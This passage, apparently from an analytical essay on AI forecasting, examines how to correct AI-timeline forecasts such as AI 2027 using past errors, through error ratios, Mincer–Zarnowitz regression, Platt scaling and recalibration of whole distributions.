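| 58% | February, lowest average by category | 36 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 60% | August, Kokotajlo's slower case | 35 | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | February, working figure | 32 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | August, low end | 30 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
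| 75% | August, working figure; February, mean of 15 predictions | 28 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of 15 predictions | 25 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | August, high end | 23 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The February figures alone range from May 2027 to April 2028. The eleven-month gap comes from whether the grader averages the scores by category or by individual prediction, and whether the grader uses a mean or a median. With the 15 individual predictions, using the median instead of the mean makes the start of the takeoff three months earlier.

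A geometric mean would give another answer, because the individual scores are uneven. METR's time horizon was at 104% of the forecast pace by one of the group's measures. Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's own software research, was at about 17%. The plain average of those two is 60%, and scaling by it puts the start of takeoff in early 2028. The geometric mean is 42%, which puts it in mid-2029.

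Faster progress between February and August may explain some of the rise from 65% to 75%, but the group also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025. One of the mid-2025 predictions was that AI would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best score was 74.5%, which is only about a fifth of the expected gain, so removing that prediction would by itself raise the average. Removing the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, would have lowered it somewhat.

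The worst miss in August was on public awareness of AI, which the scenario predicted would rise much more than one survey shows. Awareness is fair to include when grading a scenario, but it seems a poor input to a timelines multiplier, since AI does not improve faster when more people have heard of it. Excluding awareness would make the August pace higher and the rescaled dates earlier.

### What the forecasters did with the rescaled dates

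The group adjusted the multiplier's dates because in February it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow down, which a constant multiplier leaves out. It used its AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. The group first set the model so that, with no slowdown, the takeoff fell on the rescaled dates, then switched the slowdown back on. This delayed and lengthened the takeoff, which had run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and now ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, which would shorten the takeoff again.

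Even the adjusted start was earlier than either author's own forecast. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 at the time, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Kokotajlo's median then moved a long way, mostly for other reasons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone was an "Automated Coder", AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August his median moved again, to November 2027. He says he moved the model's answer one month earlier to reflect the 75% grading. Lifland and colleagues give medians for the other two authors, Lifland (January 2030) and Brendan Halstead (January 2029). Neither listed the grading among the reasons for his adjustments.

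If Kokotajlo made no other change to his median, the model's date was December 2027, the multiplier's was August 2027, and his one-month change took him about a quarter of the way from the first to the second. Such a small change seems sensible. Moving the whole way would have counted much of the same evidence twice, because the model already used time horizons, revenue and coding uplift to set the date of the Automated Coder, and the grading scored progress on closely related quantities.

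The choice of which forecast to correct also matters. Rescaling *AI 2027* corrects the forecast that contained the errors, so the errors and the date come from the same set of beliefs. Kokotajlo made a new forecast in August, after seeing 16 months of results. Multiplying its wait by 1.33, the ratio that corresponds to 75%, would have moved his date later, even though the evidence had led him to move it earlier.

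### Which forecast the ratio grades

An error ratio divides by the forecast median, but *AI 2027* used the mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain in a note added to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Distributions of waiting times usually have a long tail on the late side, so the median falls after the mode. A well-calibrated group that publishes its most likely scenario should therefore expect events to run slower than the scenario more often than not. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the group's medians could have been too early, about right or too late.

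Lifland's old forecast shows how much difference this makes. When the scenario came out, his median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The scenario had it arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 31 months, in October 2027. Lifland's median wait was about 63 months (to the middle of 2030), so his error ratio would be roughly 0.5. The same pace that lengthens the scenario's waits by a third would halve those in his median forecast. This is only a projection, because the milestone has not been reached, and in August Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate than the December 2028 date from the group's original timelines model.

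The published forecast can also contain mistakes, as the group's graph of predicted time horizons did. METR's measurements showed progress at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind the scenario. Adjusting the 21 months for the first ratio gives a takeoff in November 2027, and adjusting for the second gives December 2026. The first ratio compares progress with the forecast readers saw, and the second compares it with something closer to what the authors believed, so the second seems better for correcting their next forecast.

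### When the pace changes

Multiplying a wait by a constant assumes that progress keeps the same speed relative to the forecast all the way to the event. If the pace multiplier at time $u$ is $v(u)$, an event that the forecast put at wait $T$ actually arrives at $T'$, where

$$\int_0^{T'} v(u)\,du = T$$

With a constant $v$, this reduces to $T' = T/v$, the calculation above. If $v$ varies, the takeoff date depends on the pace after the last grading. Suppose progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace for the 16 months from April 2025 to August 2026. That covers 12 of the scenario's 21 months and leaves nine. If the pace then doubles to 150%, those nine months take six calendar months, and the takeoff begins in February 2027. If it falls to 50%, they take 18, and the takeoff begins in February 2028. If it stays at 75%, the takeoff begins in August 2027.

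The AI Futures Project ran into this within three months. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world in early November 2026 should have been about five months behind the scenario. Instead, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario reached only five months later. They inferred this from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

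This compares one measure with an average of many, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The comparison still changed the authors' minds. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this shift went too far and put the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He pointed out that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

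Stretching the takeoff is even harder to defend than stretching the time before it. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff lasts about 18 months. The 65% comes from grading predictions about 2025, when AI was doing little of the research. Errors about that year's revenue and benchmarks have no obvious bearing on how fast AI research goes during the takeoff, when AI does nearly all of it.

### Turning scores into time

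Many AI forecasts predict the value of a number on a given date rather than when something will happen, so they have no waiting time to divide. The gap between the predicted and actual values must first be converted into a gap in time, and the result depends on how the number is assumed to grow.

The AI Digest forecast of AI revenue for 2025, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, is a good test. From the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, forecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise by $9.6 billion, to $16 billion, and it rose by $24 billion. On a linear scale, progress was therefore 2.5 times as fast as forecast. On a logarithmic scale, they expected revenue to multiply by 2.5 and it multiplied by 4.75, which gives

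$$\frac{\ln 4.75}{\ln 2.5} \approx 1.7$$

Revenue would have passed $16 billion in under five months if it had risen by the same number of dollars each month, or in about seven months if it had risen by the same percentage each month. A forecaster who applied these errors without adjustment would cut a ten-year wait to 4.0 years using the linear conversion, or 5.9 using the logarithmic one.

Revenue at these companies has grown by large multiples each year, so the logarithmic conversion is more realistic. But it still counts the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion as the forecasters' error. Epoch AI found that many of those who explained their answers seemed to be extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. It is probably fairer to treat the median answer as a forecast of the 3.4-fold growth it implied. Progress was only about 1.3 times as fast as that, so a ten-year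 wait becomes 7.9 years. Depending on the method, the same forecast and outcome give corrected waits from four years to nearly eight.

Todd came to think that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one rising from 10% to 20%, as it is on a logarithmic scale. This rule works well for low scores but fails for high ones, because a score of 60% cannot double. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, AI started at 35%, forecasters expected 62%, and the result was 82%. Progress was 1.7 times as fast as forecast on a linear scale and 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic one. It was 1.9 times as fast if the odds of solving a task (solved tasks divided by unsolved ones) grow exponentially, which allows for the ceiling at 100%. If a full history of scores is available, it is better to look up the day on which AI passed the forecast score than to convert scores into a speed.

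An error ratio from a single measurement cannot distinguish a late start from slow progress, as the uplift score of 17% shows. The AI Futures Project said the score was low mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for April. Treating 17% as the pace of progress stretches the 21-month wait to more than ten years and puts the takeoff in 2035. But if uplift was rising about as fast as expected from a lower starting level, the scenario was about nine months late on this measure, and the takeoff moves to October 2027.

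### Events that had already happened

Some forecasters predict a date years away for something that AI can already do. The actual wait is then zero, or negative if counted back to when AI first did it. If the wait is counted as zero, the error ratio is also zero and has no logarithm. A single zero makes the geometric mean of all the ratios zero, and multiplying a forecast wait for AGI by that mean moves the predicted date to today.

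Experts have underestimated AI progress more than once. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers that Alexander graded, nine milestones came early, and three of those had already happened when the researchers answered. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. The experts expected AI to reach one biosecurity threshold around 2030, but AI had reached it by early 2025.

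Ratios close to zero cause nearly as much trouble. A forecaster might have five resolved forecasts, four of events that came exactly on time and one of an event she expected in five years. If the fifth event came a month after she made the forecast, $k$ is 0.44. If it came after a week, $k$ is 0.33, and after a day, 0.22. Her ten-year AGI median becomes 4.4, 3.3 or 2.2 years. She is no less skilled a forecaster if she was wrong by five years minus a day than if she was wrong by five years minus a month, but her corrected median is half as long.

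Dropping the zeros makes the arithmetic possible, but it excludes the forecasts that most overestimated the wait, and so pushes the correction towards later dates. Setting a minimum wait of, say, one month keeps those forecasts in, but the arbitrary choice of minimum then determines the answer. The median of the ratios is less affected by zeros. The forecaster from the start of this section had ratios of 1.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.5, with a median of 0.58, and adding a zero only lowers it to 0.5. However, the median ignores how large the biggest errors were, which is a real loss when the record is small.

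There is also a case for keeping these events out of the ratio and reporting them separately. Someone who does not know that AI has already passed a test is wrong about the present, but may still be good at judging how fast things will change. Showing her the latest results might correct her AGI forecast more accurately than any multiplier would.

### Comparison with reference class forecasting

Planners of large construction projects have long corrected budgets and schedules in a similar way. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why such projects go wrong, developed this correction into a formal method called reference class forecasting, drawing on ideas from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The planner finds finished projects of the same kind, such as urban railways, and divides each one's final cost by its original budget. She then raises the new project's budget according to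 those ratios.

Suppose ten past railways had cost ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5. Half of them cost no more than 1.2 times their budget, and eight cost no more than 1.6 times. For a railway with an estimated cost of $100 million, a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would ask for $160 million. She chooses her multiplier from the range of past ratios according to how much risk she will accept. The geometric mean gives only one central correction, and multiplying by it doesn't change the forecast's proportional width.

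The railway planner also has advantages that an AGI forecaster lacks. She is comparing a new railway with finished ones, and each has a positive cost in dollars, so she has no zeros to deal with and no benchmark scores to convert. She may have dozens of past projects from different cities and decades, whose errors are less likely to be correlated than those of AI forecasts. There are no finished examples of AGI, so the forecaster has to take error ratios from forecasts of benchmarks, revenue or mathematics problems, mostly over waits of a year or two, and apply them to a different kind of event that may be decades away.

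Choosing railways as the comparison involves judgement, since a planner could compare a tunnel under a harbour with all railways, all tunnels or all underwater construction, and get a different budget each time. With AI forecasts, the choice of comparison can even reverse the direction of the correction.

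## Regressing outcomes on forecasts

A single multiplier scales a six-month forecast and a 24-year forecast by the same proportion, which is a mistake if a forecaster's errors depend on how far ahead she looks. The forecaster who expected four events after 6, 12, 18 and 30 months saw them happen after 9, 6, 12 and 15. Her shortest forecast was too short and the other three were too long. Averaging the ratios hides this pattern, but a regression, which fits a line through the forecasts and outcomes, preserves it.

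### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, plotted economic outcomes against forecasts and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{forecast} + \text{error}$$

If forecasts of every size are right on average, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. If $b$ is below 1, the forecasts are too spread out, and the high ones should come down relative to the low ones. A forecaster can also use the line to correct a new forecast by putting it in and reading off the adjusted figure. According to Mincer and Zarnowitz, this works only if the process she is forecasting and her way of forecasting it both stay basically the same.

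To test whether $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, add up the squared errors of the original forecasts ($SSE_0$) and the squared distances of the outcomes from the fitted line ($SSE_1$). With $n$ forecasts, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(SSE_0 - SSE_1)/2}{SSE_1/(n-2)}$$

The fitted line's total squared error is never larger than that of the original forecasts, so the test checks whether the improvement is bigger than chance would usually produce. Forecasts can fail the test and still be right on average, for example when short forecasts that are too short balance long ones that are too long. Holden and Peel (1990) point out in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts* that $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ is sufficient for unbiased forecasts but not necessary.

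For waiting times, the regression works better on logarithms:

$$\ln(\text{actual wait}) = a + b \ln(\text{forecast wait}) + \text{error}$$

The corrected wait is then $e^a \times \text{forecast}^{\,b}$. If $b$ is fixed at 1, this is just the forecast times $e^a$, and the best-fitting $e^a$ is exactly the geometric mean of the error ratios. A single error ratio is therefore a regression in which someone has assumed $b = 1$ instead of estimating it. (Yes-or-no questions have probabilities instead of waits, so they need a logistic regression.)

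If $b$ is not 1, the multiplier depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, with waits measured in years. Forecasts of 2, 5 and 24 years become about 1.6, 3.1 and 9.3 years, so the multipliers are 0.81, 0.62 and 0.39. A one-year forecast stays the same, and a six-month forecast grows to just over seven months. The same line has $a = 0.75$ when waits are measured in months, so $a$ means little unless the units are given.

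This formula should be applied only to the median. Applying it to the quartiles of the LEAP experts' forecast would change the range from 13 to 39 years to 6 to 13 years, which is narrower even relative to the median. A slope estimated across many questions is not evidence that any one forecast was too wide. The range around a corrected median has to come from the scatter of past outcomes around the regression line.

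Software developers' estimates show slopes below 1. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) finds that, across 61,817 programming tasks, the actual time in minutes was about $1.5 \times \text{estimate}^{0.85}$. By that formula, tasks estimated at under 15 minutes tended to run over, while tasks estimated at an hour took about 49 minutes. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) finds a similar relationship at another company, $1.1 \times \text{estimate}^{0.87}$ in hours. Both datasets record working time, not calendar time, so they are only a loose guide to waits for AI events.

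For the forecaster with four events, $b$ is 0.38. The regression shortens her AGI median from ten years to 1.9, while a single multiplier shortened it to 7.1. The test gives no reason to believe the lower figure, because $F$ is 3.7, and with only four events, a forecaster who needed no correction would score at least that high 21% of the time.

### Extending the line to 24 years

Most AI forecasts with known outcomes looked ahead a few years at most, and the LEAP experts' median wait for AGI is 24 years. Standard regression theory gives the cost of stretching the line that far. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of the prediction error for a new forecast is

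$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of past outcomes around the line, $x^*$ is the logarithm of the new forecast, $\bar{x}$ is the average logarithm of the past forecasts, and $S_{xx}$ is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 covers the scatter of individual events, $1/n$ covers uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope. To get a range, multiply the square root of the whole expression by a value from the $t$-distribution with $n - 2$ degrees of freedom. (The 2 is for the two coefficients.)

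Suppose a forecaster has ten resolved questions, with two forecasts each of one, two, three, four and five years. The fitted line again has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, and outcomes typically differ from it by a factor of two ($s = 0.69$).

| Forecast wait | Corrected median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 1.1 to 9.0 years |
| 24 years | 9.3 years | 1.9 to 44 years |

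The top of the range is about eight times the bottom for the two-year forecast and 23 times for the 24-year one. Nearly all of that widening comes from the slope term, which rises from 0.13 at five years to 1.53 at 24 years, where it contributes more than the scatter of individual events. The 95% interval for $b$ runs from about −0.2 to 1.6, so ten questions are too few to distinguish a forecaster who needs no correction from one whose forecasts contain no information about timing.

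If the line's height at the average past forecast, here about 2.6 years, stays fixed, every 0.1 added to $b$ lengthens the corrected AGI wait by 25%. Reducing the standard error of $b$ to 0.1 would take about 150 independent questions of one to five years. A few long questions would help much more than many short ones. Five one-year questions and five 15-year questions would give a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.39 for the ten in the example.

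A single error ratio avoids this widening only because it assumes that $b$ is 1. With the same ten questions and the same scatter, its 80% range would run from the corrected median divided by 2.7 to the corrected median times 2.7, whether the forecast was for two years or 24. This range looks more precise only because it leaves out the uncertainty about the slope.

The regression's own range may also be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the data. In the SiP data, the relationship isn't linear even within the observed range. For tasks estimated at 100 hours, the line predicts about 60 hours, but the geometric mean of the actual times was 38 hours.

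### Why the slope comes out too low

Random noise in forecasts pulls $b$ towards zero. Suppose each recorded forecast is the forecaster's considered judgement plus some noise from haste, rounding or the wording of the question. On the logarithmic scale, the regression then finds

$$b_{\text{fitted}} = b_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\text{variance of judgements}}{\text{variance of judgements} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

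A forecaster with no bias gets a $b$ of 0.7 if her judgements are spread evenly over one, two, three, four and five years and noise typically moves each by a factor of about 1.45. Her regression line passes through the geometric mean of 2.6 years and reduces a 24-year forecast to about 12 years.

That low slope would be useful for correcting her forecast on another question of the same kind. A noisy five-year forecast from her is more likely to be too long than too short, so moving it towards her average should make it more accurate. But her average is 2.6 years because someone chose questions that would resolve soon, which is no reason to expect AGI sooner. Her AGI forecast may also be more or less noisy than her others. If the forecast being corrected is instead the median of a large panel, much of the individual noise has already averaged out.

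Question wording is one likely source of noise. Zhang and colleagues asked some AI researchers how many years it would take to reach a given probability of human-level AI, and asked others for the probability after a given number of years. The first group's timelines were 57% shorter. In a regression that mixed milestones from both kinds of question, that difference would count as variation in the forecasts.

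Noise also makes the fitted line depend on which variable is regressed on which. Shape of Code's *uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) describes how this has puzzled researchers who model software costs, because a line predicting effort from project size disagrees with one predicting size from effort. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found a similar problem in research on cost overruns. Studies that sorted projects by actual cost found larger percentage overruns in larger projects, while studies that sorted them by estimated cost found the reverse or no change. They attribute this partly to a statistical artefact. Long AI forecasts could likewise look too long just because the grader sorted by forecast.

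Pooling individual answers also pulls the slope down. When hundreds of experts forecast the same milestone, their forecasts differ but share one outcome, so the slope within that question is zero. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, avoids this problem by running a separate regression for each forecaster. A grader could also use the median forecast for each question, since counting every answer would add thousands of rows but no new outcomes.

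Using only events that have already happened probably causes the largest distortion. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes equal numbers of forecasts with medians of one, two and five years, all with quartiles at half and double the median. Someone grades her after five years. By then 94% of the one-year events have happened, 81% of the two-year events and 50% of the five-year events. The events left out are all late, and most of them had five-year forecasts. Among the events that have happened, the geometric mean waits are 0.88, 1.4 and 2.2 years. The regression gives an $a$ of about −0.10 and a $b$ of about 0.58 instead of the correct 0 and 1, so it cuts a 24-year forecast to less than six years.

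The 2016 survey of AI researchers gives an even more extreme line. Zhang and colleagues counted two of its milestones as met. The poker milestone took about three years, when researchers had expected about five, and the Atari milestone took almost four, when they had expected about 17. A line through those two points has a $b$ of roughly 0.17 and turns a 24-year forecast into four years. Such a short result was almost inevitable, because no event in the count could have taken more than about five and a half years. Any regression on AI dates would need one of the statistical methods that also use forecasts that are still open.

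### Whether the correction has worked elsewhere

Economists have used this regression on far longer records than AI forecasters have. Mincer and Zarnowitz applied it to forecasts of four US economic measures for 1953 to 1963, fitting each line to only ten or eleven forecasts. For the level of each measure, eight of the nine slopes were between 0.91 and 0.97, and the ninth, for spending on plant and equipment, was 0.61. Slopes near 1 are easier to get when a series mostly follows a trend. When they used yearly changes instead, the slopes ranged from 0.50 to 1.30. They attributed some of the low slopes to errors in the starting figures available to forecasters, similar to the outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey.

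Most of those forecasts failed the test of $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, mainly because they were too low on average. Later results were less stable. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) found that inflation forecasts made since 1968 did very badly on the test, although forecasts of several other measures did much better. Croushore reports in *Forecast bias in two dimensions* that some economists came to treat such bias as established, but that tests on later data reversed the result.

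A forecaster's record can fail the test even if a correction based on it would not improve the next forecast. Clements examined 50 professional forecasters, who each made an average of 55 forecasts for each measure and horizon. Between 64% and 94% of them failed the test on forecasts a year ahead, depending on the measure and the version of the official data. Clements then corrected their forecasts, almost always using only outcomes they could have known at the time. Average absolute errors fell by 3 to 10%, and the least accurate forecasters tended to improve the most.

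Correcting pooled forecasts has worked less well, and both of the AGI forecasts used here are pooled. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, fitted the regression to past errors in average forecasts for three quarters ahead, then used it to correct each new forecast in turn. The correction made forecasts worse for nine of the 12 measures tested, which included inflation, growth and unemployment, and raised the squared error by 48% for one measure of inflation.

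Interest rates were an exception, because forecasters kept underestimating a decline that lasted decades. The regression improved forecasts for six of eight rates. A simpler correction, which adjusted each forecast by the average past error without changing the slope, improved all eight and beat the regression on each. For the ten-year rate, it cut squared error by 29.5%, compared with 5.4% for the regression. This simpler correction is the closest equivalent to a single error ratio, but it made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 other measures.

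*Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2026) tested the same simple correction on inflation forecasts, using average errors from the previous five or ten years. Applying it every time raised the typical error by 6 to 25%. Halving the correction and applying it only when a test detected bias lowered the typical error by 0 to 6%, but no improvement was statistically significant. *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) instead recommends always correcting, without waiting for a test. But it studied conditions in which the test's assumptions held, whereas the bias in Croushore's inflation forecasts changed over time, as the bias in AI forecasts also seems to have.

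### What a regression on AI dates would need

There may be no published regression of the actual dates of AI milestones on their forecast dates. Zhang and colleagues used regressions to explain why researchers' AI timeline forecasts differed, not to compare those forecasts with outcomes.

A useful regression would need the forecast date and median wait for every question in a set, including those still open, and an agreed date for each event that had happened. The forecasts should come from the same group, answering questions with the same wording. Some should be for events expected within months and others for events expected decades away, because the slope depends heavily on the range of waits. The events should also have different causes.

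The 2016 survey is the best starting point, since its respondents expected some milestones to take more than a decade and ten years have now passed. Anyone using it would still have to settle the disputed dates and adjust for the fact that it asked when milestones would become feasible.

Until someone does this, $b = 1$ seems the best central assumption for AI. Noise, pooling and missing late events all lower the estimated slope, which makes AGI look closer, and estimating the slope did worse than keeping it at 1 for all eight interest rates. But the true slope could easily differ from 1, and even a small difference matters for a 24-year forecast. If a forecaster is unbiased at 2.6 years, varying $b$ from 0.7 to 1.1 moves her corrected AGI wait from 12 to 30 years.

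## Adjusting stated probabilities

Many AI forecasts give only a probability, with no waiting time to multiply or regress. A forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of passing some test by 2028 may have no view on when it will pass. But if a quarter of the events she rates at 10% happen, it makes sense to read her next 10% as 25%. Statisticians can fit such corrections to single probabilities and to whole distributions of dates.

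### Logistic recalibration

The usual method works on odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $p'$ is the corrected one. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling, after John Platt, who used the same kind of curve in 1999 to turn a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

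The number $a$ corrects bias by multiplying the odds of every event by $e^a$, so a positive $a$ raises every probability. The number $b$ corrects confidence. A value above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, which suits an underconfident forecaster, and a value below 1 moves them towards 50%. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the probabilities stay the same.

| Stated probability | Odds tripled ($a = 1.1$, $b = 1$) | Underconfidence corrected ($a = 0$, $b = 2$) | Overconfidence corrected ($a = 0$, $b = 0.5$) |
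|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 75% |

Tripling the odds and halving the log-odds both turn 10% into 25%, but the first raises a 90% forecast to 96% and the second lowers it to 75%. Someone with data only on forecasts near 10% therefore can't tell whether the forecaster generally underestimates probabilities or is generally overconfident.

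Logistic regression chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed yeses and noes most probable. The data must include both outcomes.

### Evidence from yes-or-no questions

Prieto fitted this kind of line to 23 yes-or-no AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020, separately from the tournament he mainly studied. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. His overconfidence measure is 1 divided by $b$, so a value above 1 would mean overconfidence. He estimated it at 0.483, with a 95% interval from 0.145 to 1.001.

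That makes $b$ about 2.1, so these forecasters were, if anything, underconfident. Correcting for this would turn a 10% forecast into 1% and a 90% forecast into 99%. But the interval for $b$ runs from 1.0 to 6.9, and at 6.9 a 10% forecast would become about one in four million. Prieto calls the evidence of underconfidence very weak, and it doesn't justify moving an AGI forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

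A larger set of questions still leaves it unclear whether stated probabilities need adjusting. In 2023 Metaculus scored its users' forecasts on 64 yes-or-no AI questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. The users scored 0.207. In Metaculus' simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

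Metaculus also scored a second version of the crowd's forecasts, which gives more weight to users with good records and then extremises the result (pushes it away from 50%, as a $b$ above 1 does). This version scored 0.182 on the yes-or-no questions, a clear improvement. But on 88 numeric and date questions, scored by averaging Brier scores over every possible threshold, it did slightly worse than the ordinary crowd forecast, at 0.103 against 0.096. According to a comment on the analysis, the crowd was already overconfident on the numeric questions where it scored worst, and extremising added to the overconfidence.

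That explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the worst-scoring forecasts in any set tend to be overconfident. But Prieto found a similar pattern in his tournament. When progress fell short of the median forecast, it was more likely to land below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it would land below the 10th in only a fifth of such cases. He scored the extremised version, which may have caused some of this. An AGI forecast is a distribution over dates, so it is more like the numeric questions than the yes-or-no ones, and any change to its confidence should probably make it wider.

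### The bot tournaments

Logistic recalibration has had its clearest success with bots, programs that use language models to make forecasts. Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from its tournaments in the first half of 2025, and their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, a statistically significant gain. A forecaster gains about as much by saying 62% instead of 60% for an event that then happens.

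These tournaments had far more questions than any set of forecasts about AI. Wilson and Bash report that 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions in the first quarter, and Metaculus counts 54 bot makers and 348 questions in the second. With that many outcomes, two numbers are fairly easy to estimate. But the gain is convincing only to the extent that it holds on questions left out of the fit.

The result transfers poorly to AGI. The second-quarter questions covered politics, economics, sport and much else, and all had answers by the end of the quarter. About 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Answering 20% every time would score 0.16, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. So $a$ may partly reflect how often Metaculus questions resolve "no", which has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive.

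Bots may also make different mistakes from people. One bot maker found that his bot answered "yes" too often, an error that $a$ can correct. Another capped his bot's probabilities at both ends to limit the damage from overconfidence, which $b$ can correct.

Outside AI, some researchers correct human experts' probabilities. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists experts' median forecasts for six events in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), alongside versions adjusted by a "pessimism calibration". Publishing both is good practice because readers who distrust the correction can ignore it.

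### Remapping a whole distribution

A forecast of when AGI will arrive gives a probability for every date, so it needs a correction for every probability. One approach builds on the statistician Philip Dawid's work in the 1980s on checking forecasts by their outcome percentiles. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, turned it into a simple procedure. Take the outcome percentile of every resolved forecast. For each probability $p$, count the share of outcomes that fell at or below it, and call that share $R(p)$. Then replace every probability in the new forecast with its counted share:

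$$F'(t) = R(F(t))$$

A forecaster's stated probabilities can be corrected by replacing each one with the share of past outcomes that fell below the corresponding point in the forecasts. If only 30% of outcomes fell below the stated medians, a stated 50% becomes 30%. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the stated 95th percentiles, 95% becomes 80%. The dates in the forecast stay the same, and only their probabilities change. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with a model whose 90% ranges contained only 50% of outcomes. Its 99% ranges contained 90%, so the procedure relabels them as 90% ranges.

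Suppose a forecaster has ten resolved forecasts, with outcome percentiles of 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Only three are below 0.5, so events have tended to come later than she expected. Suppose also that her AGI forecast has a median of ten years and quartiles at five and twenty. Correcting for this pattern lowers her probability of AGI within ten years from 50% to 30%. Half of her outcomes were at or below 0.60, so her old 60th percentile becomes the new median, which is about 13 years if her distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

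Ten outcomes are far too few for this correction. Even a calibrated forecaster would have three or fewer of ten independent outcomes fall below her medians 17% of the time. The correction is even less reliable at the ends of the distribution. None of the ten outcomes fell below 0.15 or above 0.95, so the corrected forecast gives AGI a 0% chance of arriving in the next 3.4 years and a 100% chance of arriving within 54. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases, but with ten points that curve still rises in steps. A two-number correction like Cox's is safer for a short record because it never reduces a positive probability to zero.

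Kuleshov and colleagues tested their procedure on eight standard datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples each. It improved a simple linear model's calibration on six datasets and made it slightly worse on two. They say that a recalibrated median or other quantile gets worse only if there is too little data or if the new cases differ from the old ones. Both problems probably apply to AGI forecasts.

Remapping also has the problem of mixed questions, because the different kinds of question in Prieto's tournament would move an AGI forecast in different directions.

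### What a change in probability does to dates

Correcting a forecast's probabilities also moves its dates, and moves them more when the forecast is wider. Tripling the odds turns 25% into 50%, so the old lower quartile becomes the new median. For the forecaster with quartiles at five and twenty years, that cuts the median from ten years to five. If her quartiles were at 2.5 and 40 years, the same correction would cut the median from ten years to 2.5. Correcting by an error ratio instead would shorten both forecasts by the same proportion.

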